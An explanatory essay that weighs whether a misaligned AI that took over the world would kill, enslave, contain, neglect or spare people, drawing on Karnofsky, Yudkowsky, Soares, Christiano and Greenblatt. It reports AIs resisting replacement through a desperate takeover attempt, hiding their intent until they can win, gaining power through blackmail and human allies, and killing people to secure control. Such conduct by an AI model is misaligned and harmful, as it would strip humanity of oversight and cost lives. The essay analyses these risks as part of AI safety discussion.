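# Would a misaligned AI that defeated humanity kill or enslave people?

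## What it means for an AI to defeat humanity

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for about two decades that such a system, or many of them acting together, could become capable enough to take control of the world away from people. Much of this writing also claims, often in the same sentence, that everyone would then die. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Popular versions sometimes predict slavery instead.

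An AI could take control of the world without killing everyone, so the claim that it would kill them needs its own argument. It might instead put people to work, confine them, ignore them or look after them. Writers who agree that losing control is a serious danger disagree widely about which outcome would follow. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that carrying out a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal "would kill all humans, with very high probability". *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* starts from a lasting loss of control and treats extinction as a separate risk, mainly in the transitional period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. The vocabulary is also ambiguous. In the comments under Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), one reader asked whether "P(doom)", the field's slang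 for the probability of disaster, meant the probability of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

### Why an AI might seek control

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains how misalignment could arise. Developers train an AI by trial and error and reward the behaviour that human judges rate well, but the judges are sometimes wrong. A system that gives whatever answer the judge will believe scores as well as an honest system when the judge is right, and better when the judge is mistaken, so training favours it even though the developers wanted honesty. By "aim" Karnofsky means that the AI selects actions that fit a plan, as a chess program selects moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate, and the term does not imply consciousness or malice.

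Two older ideas complete the case. The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. We can't infer from it which aims a trained system will have. Instrumental convergence is the observation that many of the same steps are useful for very different aims, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and clearing away obstacles. Karnofsky sums it up by saying that whatever your aims are, you can probably achieve them better if you control the whole world. He adds that this is not literally true, and that he finds this part of his argument less convincing than the rest.

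Even if instrumental convergence is right, it supports only the claim that an AI would seek control. In this argument, people are possible obstacles because they might switch the AI off. An AI that has made itself impossible to switch off has removed that obstacle, whether or not those people are still alive.

### Defeat, takeover and existential catastrophe

Karnofsky defined defeat twice in 2022, and the definitions differ in how they treat death. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he uses the word for an outright loss that could leave everybody "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and excludes subtle manipulation and a less informed public. In a later essay on why AIs might aim to defeat humanity, he says they do so when they gain control of the world, so that they and not humans determine what happens in it. He says this could involve killing people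 or simply "containing" them so that they cannot interfere.

The second version drops enslavement and, more importantly, mentions what happens to people only as examples, not as part of the definition. Defeat now depends on who makes the decisions. This exactly fits a world where AIs make every decision of consequence while people live comfortably and go where they like, which the earlier wording fits badly. Only the later wording leaves anything to investigate, because if "defeat" already means death, slavery or confinement, it makes no sense to ask whether a defeated humanity might be left alone.

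"Takeover" is a narrower term than "defeat". Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) defines it as misaligned AIs, not controlled by any group of humans, seizing effectively all the power held by civilisations that originated on Earth. The paper was published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Under this definition, a general who stages a coup with obedient AI soldiers has not brought about an AI takeover. Greenblatt also excludes cases where the AIs acquire power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain, and cases where digital descendants of humanity, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. Excluding the cases where AIs keep their bargains probably makes takeovers deadlier than defeats in general, because the people they bargained with are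 presumably still alive.

Humans could also lose their influence in many small steps and end up defeated without any seizure of power. Writers call this gradual disempowerment.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, distinguished in 2023 between dying and having a bad future. He uses "takeover" more loosely than Greenblatt does, for any outcome where AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. Everyone could survive such an outcome, and Christiano allows that it may not be objectively terrible, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average. He also distinguishes people whom an AI kills from people who die soon afterwards of something else, such as a more destructive war during the rapid change that AI sets off. A count of all deaths in the decade after powerful AI arrives will therefore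 include many people whom no AI had any reason to kill.

"Existential catastrophe" is broader still. Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002 to cover outcomes that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his examples include extinction and a dystopia that humanity could never recover from.

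On either definition, an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, or even a single death. If AIs took the rest of the reachable universe and left eight billion people and their descendants permanently confined to Earth, safe and well fed, humanity would still lose nearly everything it might have become. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the loss of all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if people lived on in the remainder.

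This partly explains why the step from control to death so often gets little attention. In the discussion under his own post, Soares says that which small future humanity might end up with, if any, matters little compared with securing the universe as a whole. On that view, living on a comfortable reservation is nearly as bad as extinction. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, and compared the talk of certain death to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will shortly kill everybody. Soares answered that he guesses people who profess such priorities would find on reflection that they were mistaken. He may be right, but a parent who asks whether her children will live is asking a clear question, and arguments about the future of the universe don't answer it.

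### What could happen to people

Five words cover most of what an AI in control might do.

An AI that has defeated humanity kills people if its actions cause their deaths, whether death was the purpose or a by-product. It enslaves them if it keeps them alive and forces them to work for its aims. It contains them if it keeps them alive and stops them from interfering with those aims without forcing them to work, for example by confining them to a walled territory or banning them from building computers. It neglects them if it neither harms nor helps them, and they live on whatever it leaves. It protects them if it spends some resources, even very few, on keeping them alive or giving them what they want.

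These outcomes can overlap or turn into one another. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that both contains and protects humans. It separates them so that they cannot kill each other, then grants each of them wishes within an energy budget. In the book's account, most people end up ruining their minds or their lives. Neglect can become killing if an AI ignores people while its factories spread and eventually make the air unbreathable. Enslavement could start before AIs take power. Karnofsky lists blackmail and other threats, alongside sincere promises of better treatment later, among the ways AIs might recruit human helpers. People working under such threats are doing forced labour, which might last a few months or for ever.

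### Hard cases

Death would seem to be the clearest of the five. It turns out to be the one where careful writers differ most.

An AI could scan every human brain without asking, destroying the bodies in the process, and run the scans as software, which is known as uploading. Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who would not accept it on reflection, and they may object to the scan itself or to what happens to them afterwards. He does not count it as death if the person consented or would accept the result after thinking it over.

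Soares is stricter about what counts as survival. He finds it plausible that an AI would store human brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he gives some plausibility to "exotic afterlives", in which someone or something restores the dead. But every way he finds plausible for humanity to continue involves an event he counts "pretty squarely" as death. Another commenter on the same page takes nearly the opposite view, and their rough estimate of killings excludes any future where the AI cryopreserves everyone's brain and revives the people later.

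An AI might leave everyone's body unharmed but rewire their brains so that they heartily approve of it. Greenblatt considers outcomes of this kind unlikely, but he would count these people as dead. He does the same for anyone whom an AI changes without informed consent into an extremely different person, or changes in a way the person would have thought as bad as dying. This is an unusual use of the word "dead", but a reasonable one, because the people who existed before the change are gone. Such a case also complicates the idea of enslavement. If the rewired people work gladly for the AI, nothing forces them day by day, but their gladness was itself produced by force. They would probably be slaves in the ordinary sense of the word, though by Greenblatt's count nobody is left to enslave.

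His test would miss a slower version. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that lets humanity grow and change but steers the process, so that people gradually become something that suits the AI's own strange preferences. Each person might live and die without being altered drastically enough to count, because the change builds up over generations.

The commenter who set aside frozen brains also doesn't call it killing when an AI gives everyone a normal human lifetime but does not continue human civilisation beyond that. Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of a takeover and because of it, except for people who make an informed choice to cease to exist or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. If an AI sterilised everyone and afterwards treated them well, everyone would be dead within little more than a century. That looks like extinction by Greenblatt's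 definition, though by the commenter's standard the AI would have killed no one. If births stopped because comfortable people lost interest in having children, whether this counted as extinction would depend on whether their choice was informed.

In the opposite combination, a zoo, an AI kills nearly everyone but keeps a few thousand people alive, as a curiosity or as goods to trade with aliens. Greenblatt estimates the expected share of living people who die separately from the chance that everyone dies, so the deaths in a zoo scenario count heavily toward the first estimate even though humanity is not extinct. Soares does not claim much confidence that humanity won't get something of this kind, and mentions an alien zoo and a "spare asteroid-turned-computer". The survivors would be contained, and partly protected if their keeper feeds them.

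There is less disagreement about altered copies of humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he would not count an "optimized" facsimile as survival. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but, having the power, also end the suffering of wild animals, and so keep a version of nature adjusted to human taste. Similarly, *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that preserves a version of humanity after editing it to be more palatable. Greenblatt reaches much the same conclusion, because he counts involuntary change into an extremely different person as death and does not count human-like beings as survivors if they do not really derive from anyone now living.

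The same future can have a death toll of eight billion or zero, depending on the definitions used. Suppose an AI scans everyone without asking and runs the scans in a pleasant simulated world, and the people in it decide, on reflection, that they do not mind. Everyone has died in Soares's usage and no one has in Greenblatt's, while under Karnofsky's later definition of defeat this may be a case of containment. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a worse version in one of the examples in If Anyone Builds It, where the AI leaves the digitised humans to themselves and the first to master the simulated environment become its permanent dictators. The others might well be enslaved, but by other humans, and the AI would only have neglected them after the scanning.

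When one person puts the chance that a takeover kills everyone at 90% and another at 25%, they may disagree partly about AI and partly about whether people preserved only as scans count as killed.

### Necessarily, probably, possibly

The intended strength of the inference is also ambiguous. "An AI takes control, therefore people die" could mean that death must follow, that it very likely would, or that it might.

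Hardly anyone claims that a misaligned AI that defeated humanity must kill everyone, and one coherent story in which people survive is enough to refute that claim. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which is the right warning even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. They do assert that death is overwhelmingly more likely than any alternative. The weaker claim that the AI might kill everyone is about as easy to establish as the stronger one is to refute, and it is enough for some purposes. Karnofsky, for one, thinks that anyone who accepts that AIs could defeat humanity should be worried even before hearing what the AIs would aim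 for.

The remaining word, "probably", is disputed. Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely if an AI takes over, and guesses that about half of the people then living would die.

The two camps agree on a lot, however. Soares says repeatedly that his post is about an AI that is truly indifferent, one that gives human lives no weight for or against, and that a further argument must show that real AIs would be like that. Greenblatt accepts nearly the same conditional. He thinks all humans would die if AIs had effectively all power, did not care whether humans lived, and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. Both therefore think human extinction would follow almost necessarily from their conditions, and they disagree mostly about whether those conditions would hold. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives great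 increases in capability, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Greenblatt thinks it is substantially more likely than not that AIs would have some small motivation to keep people alive.

### Routes to death and sources of restraint

Greenblatt groups the reasons people might die into three categories, which cover most of the arguments in the literature.

People could die as a side effect of an AI's industrial expansion. An AI with large ambitions would want to quickly build more factories, power plants and computers under its control, on Earth and then in space. The heat, pollution or demand for materials could destroy the conditions people need to live. The AI might also kill people deliberately, to make a takeover more likely to succeed or to keep power afterwards, and failed takeover attempts could kill many as well. Finally, because humans are prominent in an AI's training,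 it might come out of training with preferences about them, and some of those preferences might be satisfied by killing people or changing them into something else.

Real cases could combine these routes. In his reply to Soares, Christiano says the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is war between powerful AI systems. An AI racing a rival may have to grow as fast as it can, or seize resources from humans, to avoid losing. The deaths would be a by-product of industry, as in the first route, but they would be unavoidable because the AI had a strategic reason to hurry. Christiano thinks this is more likely than the familiar scenario in which an AI does not care about people at all and consumes their resources incidentally. His argument doesn't apply to a single AI with no rivals, so it matters whether "the AI" means one system or several.

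On the other side, an AI might spare people because they are useful to it, because it cares about them even slightly, or because somebody else gives it a reason to. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, on the If Anyone Builds It companion site, covers only the first two reasons. Some horses survived the arrival of the car because they still had work to do, and others because their owners loved horses. Greenblatt also gives weight to outside incentives. Aliens whom the AI eventually meets might offer it something in exchange for living humans. The AI might also engage in acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do.

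Each of these restraints can also lead to bad outcomes. Usefulness can lead to enslavement, since an AI has no reason to force people to work unless their work is worth something to it. Care of a slightly wrong kind leads to the edited humans described in the hard cases. Outside incentives can also give an AI a reason to harm people. Greenblatt mentions the possibility that an AI harms people, or is paid to harm them, to threaten another party who cares what happens to them. He expects the results to be worse than death.

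An AI's reasons to spare people would also protect them better in some situations than in others. Greenblatt's central point is that keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would take only a tiny share of the resources available to an AI with the universe ahead of it, so even a tiny amount of care, or a tiny payment, could be enough to prevent deaths as a side effect. The same amount would do little during a fight in which killing people improves the AI's chance of winning, or against an AI that actively wants people dead or different. In those cases, the motivation to spare them would have to be large, close to one of the AI's main priorities.

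## Whether an indifferent AI would kill people by using up the Earth

People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for farms and cities, usually without having anything against the animals. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why he expects a truly indifferent AI to kill people in the same way, in the course of doing something else. He quotes Yudkowsky's line "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", which has become a slogan for the idea.

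### The argument, premise by premise

The post is informal, but its argument comes down to four premises.

1. The AI can achieve its aims better with more resources.
2. People, the living things around them and the sunlight that feeds both are resources, and each is worth more to the AI than the effort of taking it.
3. The AI is able to take them, and nobody can stop it.
4. The AI is indifferent, so it has no reason to leave any of them alone.

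So the AI takes them, and people die.

The third premise only restates the supposition that the AI has defeated humanity. The first is true of many aims but not all. For example, an AI that only wanted to finish one crossword would have little use for more resources. Soares makes his argument conditional on more resources being useful to the AI, and doesn't try to prove that they would be.

Most of the objections Soares answers target the second premise. One is that Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the solar system, so the AI would mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that it could do both. A company that opens a huge mine in Australia has no reason to close a small profitable one in Wales. In the same way, the AI would have reason to harvest the living world if it got more energy out than it spent, and he thinks it clearly would.

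He offers a figure, which he says he is recalling from years ago: burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same square metre. That must be too high for the open ocean, but if it were right everywhere, burning all life on Earth would yield as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on the planet. An AI with collectors all around the Sun would gather the same amount in under a thousandth of a second. The biosphere therefore matters as fuel only to an AI that is still confined to Earth, and it gives that AI a head start of perhaps ten days. Christiano, replying under the post, calls this gain a rounding error.

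The slogan about atoms is a bit misleading, because human bodies are a tiny part of the biosphere and an AI would have little to gain from them. If an indifferent AI killed everyone, the cause would more likely be what it did to the planet.

### Heat, darkness and demolition

Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models Earth-like planets whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use exponentially. If energy use grows by around 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The result holds whether the energy comes from starlight, nuclear power or fossil fuels.

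Their subject is alien civilisations, and 1% a year is slow, but the effect of faster growth can be estimated roughly. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021). The Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and absorbs some 70% of it, so it absorbs more than 10,000 times as much power as humanity uses. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so waste heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by about 7°C, and waste heat equal to all of it by about 55°C. Both figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, which would add to the warming.

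Energy use would have to double about ten times from today's level to cause the smaller warming, and between thirteen and fourteen times to cause the larger. If it grows 1% a year, each doubling takes 70 years, so the larger warming is more than 900 years away, which fits what Balbi and Lingam found. If AI-run industry doubled every year, the larger warming would arrive in about 14 years. If it doubled every month, the planet would go from its present climate to a lethal one in little more than a year. The change from a very bad climate to an unsurvivable one would take the last three or four months.

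Many people would probably be dead before then. They depend on farmland, fresh water and breathable air, and an AI covering the continents with mines and power stations would have no reason to look after any of these. Christiano thinks industrial by-products wrecking the climate are a more important and more believable danger than the capture of sunlight. Wrecking the climate would also require much less new technology. Several commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* doubt that anyone, however intelligent, could build machines that take living things apart atom by atom. They may be right, but an AI could overheat the planet with a great many ordinary factories.

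Soares himself puts more emphasis on the AI's use of the Sun's energy. He expects the AI to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star, and says the biosphere would freeze once the sphere blocked the Earth's sunlight. One reader objected that the solar system doesn't contain enough material for this. Another replied that the other inner planets would supply more than enough, which is correct if the collectors are thin.

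The Earth is less certain to freeze than Soares suggests. Collectors use the energy they catch and then give it off as heat, and a swarm inside the Earth's orbit that shed its heat evenly in all directions would send the Earth about as much infrared as it now receives in sunlight. The Earth would freeze if the AI stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere. Otherwise the planet might stay warm in permanent darkness. But plants can't live on infrared, so anyone who depended on crops would die either way.

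An AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. The essay *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical limit on computation, which says that the maximum number of calculations a computer can do per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore consider it wasteful to leave the Sun intact.

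The Earth would add little to the AI's resources, since it has only about one 330,000th of the Sun's mass. Still, each square metre of its surface has some 12 million tonnes of rock and metal beneath it, which people on the surface need only for its gravity. Pulling the planet apart would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, so the AI would need most of its solar collectors in place before it could do this quickly. By then, the heat or the darkness would already have killed anyone without shelter.

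### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano and Greenblatt accept most of this but dispute how much the AI would gain. Christiano's first complaint is that the post gives no figure for the benefit. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources.

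These fractions are so small because there are so many stars within reach. Ord estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth today could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that could settle even a small part of that region would lose very little by leaving Earth to people. If it also left them the Sun permanently, it would give up at most one in 10²¹ of the region's stars.

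The main drawback for the AI of keeping the Earth liveable is delay. Its factories start out on Earth, so it would have to limit their heat and pollution until it could move them into space, which would slow its early growth. With exponential growth, an AI that forgoes half of what it could have used at the start stays one doubling behind. If its industry doubles every month, it reaches every later goal a month late.

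Christiano guesses that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither derives his estimate from a model, and Christiano says the length of the delay depends a lot on how the growth unfolds. These estimates are the least well-supported part of their calculation, though its conclusion would hold even if they were off by a lot.

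A late start costs the AI galaxies because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the most distant galaxies within reach are continually slipping away. At present a signal sent from Earth at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. The radius of that sphere, measured so as to factor out the expansion of space, shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion. Ord gives it as roughly one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies a year. For a delay of one month:

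1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 = 1/60,000,000,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

By delaying a month, the AI would therefore lose about a sixtieth of one billionth of the reachable galaxies, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. It would lose a fifth of a billionth by waiting a year, and one billionth by waiting five years. Even if it left the whole solar system to people and started expanding from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at about 4.25 light years away, it would lose slightly less than one billionth, provided its probes flew at close to the speed of light.

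The probes' speed doesn't change the figure much, because Ord finds nearly the same proportional losses at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but a month is only one part in 120 billion of a star's ten-billion-year life. The figure depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the analysis would need redoing if that turned out to be wrong.

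An AI might well choose to wait much longer before launching its spacecraft, for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of a successful launch by that much. An AI that spent a few decades designing better probes would lose far more galaxies through that delay than by keeping the Earth habitable.

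By the same conversion, Christiano's one part in a billion corresponds to a delay of five years, and his one part in a trillion to just under two days. He adds that on views common at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, where people tend to expect much faster growth, sparing humanity should delay the AI by hours or days rather than months. So the people most worried about a sudden, overwhelming AI should also expect sparing us to delay it the least.

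Some ways of keeping people alive would take more resources than others, which matters if the AI is willing to give up only a little. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would be one of the more demanding options, though it would probably still take less than one billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil outside would take less, since industry could carry on with few restrictions. Keeping them only as uploaded brain scans might take around one trillionth, or even less.

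An AI with a very faint preference for human survival might choose whichever of these took the fewest resources. People in a shelter would need relatively little food energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 billion watts, around one 250,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Air, water and a tolerable temperature would be harder to provide. A living planet supplies them, but once it was ruined they would have to be manufactured for every person, in places built before the outside became lethal. If the AI valued only the survival of the species, it could do far less work by building room for a few thousand people.

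### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky gave his best-known answer to this kind of argument in 2024, in reply to people who claimed that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. Suppose an AI encloses the Sun and we ask it to leave a gap so that some sunlight still reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could obviously afford it, but he still wouldn't send the money.

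The arithmetic is right. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, 150 million kilometres away. Its share of the sunlight is the radius squared divided by four times the distance squared, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $170 billion is $77. Ord's rounder figures for the Sun's total power and the power that reaches Earth give $85.

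However, this is a share of the output of a single star. For an AI that plans to use billions of galaxies the gap in the collectors costs almost nothing, and the delay is again what counts. Delays look like this on the scale of Arnault's fortune:

| Delay to the AI's expansion | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 9 cents |
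| One month | 1 in 60 billion | $2.80 |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | $170 |

So $77 is, if anything, too high a price. That doesn't hurt Yudkowsky's point, which is that a low price gives nobody a reason to pay. Arnault could find vastly more things to buy for $77 each than he has money for, so even if he spent at random, any particular stranger would almost certainly get nothing. He will spend $77 on something if he wants it, and his wealth does very little to explain why he spends it.

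Critics replied that Arnault has given large sums to charity. They also noted that he has a reason to refuse a stranger $77 that wouldn't apply to the AI. Giving that much to everyone alive would take more than $600 billion, whereas the AI would have to leave sunlight for only one Earth. These criticisms of the comparison are fair, but they don't successfully defend the claim Yudkowsky was attacking, because Arnault gave to causes he had some interest in, and an indifferent AI by definition has no interest in leaving sunlight for the Earth.

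The billionaire example doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which assumes that the AI cares slightly about people, not only that sparing them would take few resources. An AI spares people from its industrial expansion if the weight it gives their survival, as a share of everything it cares about, is greater than the share of its resources it would lose by sparing them. If the weight is exactly zero, the AI won't accept even a month's delay, which would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars, and gain it nothing it wants. If the weight is one part in a million and the loss is one part in 60 billion, the weight is far greater and the AI spares them. Both sides can accept this reasoning, but they disagree about whether the weight would be exactly zero.

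Human behaviour suggests that caring very slightly about something is common. Christiano notes that one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies would willingly spend more than this on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or on treating fictional characters well. Soares replies that if an AI has such small concerns, he expects them to be about something other than people as they are.

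### When a low price does not protect people

Even an AI that cares slightly about people might let them die, because sparing them can mean giving up much more than one part in 60 billion of what it could otherwise gain. That figure assumes the AI values a galaxy equally whether it gets it in a million years or in ten billion. Greenblatt says slight care would no longer be enough if the AI thought a month's delay would lose it much more than one part in a million of that gain.

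Even slight impatience would make delay matter much more to an AI. Economists often discount future benefits by about 3% a year. An AI that did the same would lose about 0.25% of the value it expected by waiting a month, which is about 150 million times the share of galaxies it would lose. To keep the loss from a month's delay below one part in a million, it would have to discount the future by no more than about 0.001% a year, and hardly any human institution is that patient. An AI with ordinary human impatience would also care very little about distant galaxies, since it couldn't reach them for billions of years. Most of what it valued would be nearby and in the next few decades, so the Earth would be quite valuable to it.

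Greenblatt's partial answer is that impatient AIs are less likely to take over. A takeover takes time, so they have less to gain from it, and they should be more willing to accept a deal from humans that benefits them now. This probably makes impatience less common among AIs that end up in control, though it doesn't help people if an impatient AI does take over. An AI could also want the Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares about turning the Earth into a giant data centre. For that AI, no number of other galaxies would make up for leaving the Earth alone.

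Even a perfectly patient AI would lose more by pausing to keep the Earth liveable if it had a competitor. If two equally large AIs each double their industry every month and only one pauses for a month, the other becomes twice as large, and stays that way if both then grow at the same rate. The AI that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half, so it loses a third of what it would have owned. If both had paused, each would have lost one part in 60 billion, which is about 20 billion times less. Even if the pause lasted only two days, an AI that paused alone would lose around 2% of its future holdings.

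Rivals therefore have a strong reason to agree on a slower pace, and Greenblatt counts this as a danger only where they can't coordinate. But one commenter on Soares's post remarked that several AIs could divide up the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Once the race ended, the AIs would again give up little by sparing people, but at least one of them would still have to want to. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, whether people survive depends on what that AI cares about.

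An AI might also slightly prefer that humans survive, be able to ensure it with almost none of its resources, and still never act on that preference. For a person, one part in 60 billion of an 80,000-hour career is about five thousandths of a second, which is too short even to remember an intention. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never satisfy extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work, because arranging to do so takes more effort than they think it is worth.

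He considers this outcome plausible but unlikely for an AI. An industrial expansion on this scale would involve enormous numbers of AI workers, so even a tiny fraction of their effort would amount to a large project. An AI about to boil the oceans would also be unlikely to overlook the eight billion people on Earth. The risk seems greater if the growth is very fast and many separate systems manage it, with none of them responsible for what happens to people.

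### An AI that does not want to expand

The first premise of Soares's argument might be false of the AI that takes control. It might have modest aims or dislike change. An AI content with the output of a few power stations would not need to heat the planet or enclose the Sun, and people could live around it much as they live around a military base.

Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't count on getting an AI like this. If a company built one that went into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Commercial pressure favours systems that work persistently on hard problems, and he expects the more persistent ones to find a use for more energy. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic assistant if that were the easiest way to get what it wanted.

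This is a good argument about which AIs companies will try to build. It is weaker as a prediction of what happens after humanity is defeated, because companies would no longer decide which AIs get built. An unambitious AI in control of the world could forbid anyone to build an ambitious one, and would have a motive to if it wanted to be left in peace. People would then be contained but alive. If the unambitious AI didn't forbid this, or shared power with others, the outcome would depend on the most ambitious AI. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold some power and a few of them want rapid growth, the growth will happen unless the rest reach an agreement with them or actively fight them.

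Greenblatt thinks an AI with no interest in rapid expansion might still kill people as a side effect of its other activities, so he doubts that the possibility of such an AI changes the overall picture very much. For example, an AI that wanted only to keep its own machines running for a very long time might remove the oxygen from the air, because oxygen corrodes metal.

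## Whether killing people would help an AI win power or keep it

Killing people could help an AI in a struggle for power, because survivors could switch off or bomb its data centres, or build a second AI to fight it. By contrast, an AI that strips the oxygen from the air to protect its machines gains nothing from the deaths that follow. An AI with a slight preference for human survival would probably slow its factories down for a month to save people, but it might still kill a billion people if that raised its chance of winning from 60% to 90%.

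How much killing people would help an AI depends on when it does so. Before the AI wins, killing people would remove opponents, but it could also cut off the electricity they supply, which the AI needs to run. After it wins, people could at most cause it trouble later. Other AIs may also try to take over and fail before any AI wins, and people could die in those attempts too.

### Fighting from a weak position

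Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, describes how AIs no smarter than people might defeat humanity. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. But the copies are software that runs on servers, and people could attack or shut down the few places where most servers are. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to run, and Karnofsky thinks human allies could provide it by renting servers and buying property in their own names. An AI headquarters might eventually have enough allies and weapons that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

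Mass killing would be a poor move for an AI at this stage. People operate and repair the grid that powers its servers, and its replacement chips come from factories that depend on skilled workers and suppliers in many countries. If enough of these people died, the AI would soon lose its power supply or run out of working hardware. Greenblatt adds in his notes for Redwood Research that killing fewer people might help an AI keep its human allies during a transitional period. Allies would have good reason to change sides if they heard that the AI had just destroyed a nearby city.

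An AI can also have reason to kill people because it is weak. In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. It might also find it hard to be sure that people were no danger to it without killing them. A very strong AI could perhaps disable an army's equipment and leave the soldiers unharmed, but a weaker one might have only cruder methods. Greenblatt likewise expects a larger share of people to die if the AIs are less powerful, because they would struggle to make victory nearly certain without killing more people. He thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

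An AI that relies on threats has a reason to stop killing at some point, because only living people can give in to a threat. This reason doesn't apply to an AI that wants to permanently prevent people from interfering with it.

An AI might stop depending on people well before it was strong enough to control them, and the time in between would probably be the most dangerous. Once its own robots could run the power stations and chip factories, it would lose much less by killing people, but human armies would still be a threat to it. This period could last weeks or years, depending on how soon useful robots arrived and how quickly the AI used them to gain military superiority.

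Even before then, an AI's dependence on people would protect some of them much better than others. If it needed 50 million engineers, electricians, farmers and drivers, that need would not directly give it a reason to spare the other eight billion. Their best protection would be that the 50 million might refuse to work for an AI that had killed their families.

### Attempts that fail

Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to spend most of their time behaving well and waiting for a chance to win together, much as rebels usually avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. If so, failed takeovers would come mainly from AIs that misjudged their chances or would lose their chance by waiting. For example, an AI whose developers were about to replace it might prefer a 5% chance of success to none, and it could kill a great many people before it lost. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks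 it is at least feasible that the first AI to attempt human extinction will lack the means to cause it, so a world that ends up with an all-powerful AI may already have had a near miss.

Greenblatt thinks these deaths become substantially more likely if there are many different rogue AIs, because only one of them needs to be in a position to benefit from mass deaths. Suppose each AI has a 2% chance of being in that position and killing people as a result. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and with fifty it is 64%. This calculation assumes the AIs are independent, which copies of a single model wouldn't be. Fifty copies would probably all make the same choice, so the risk would be closer to that of one AI.

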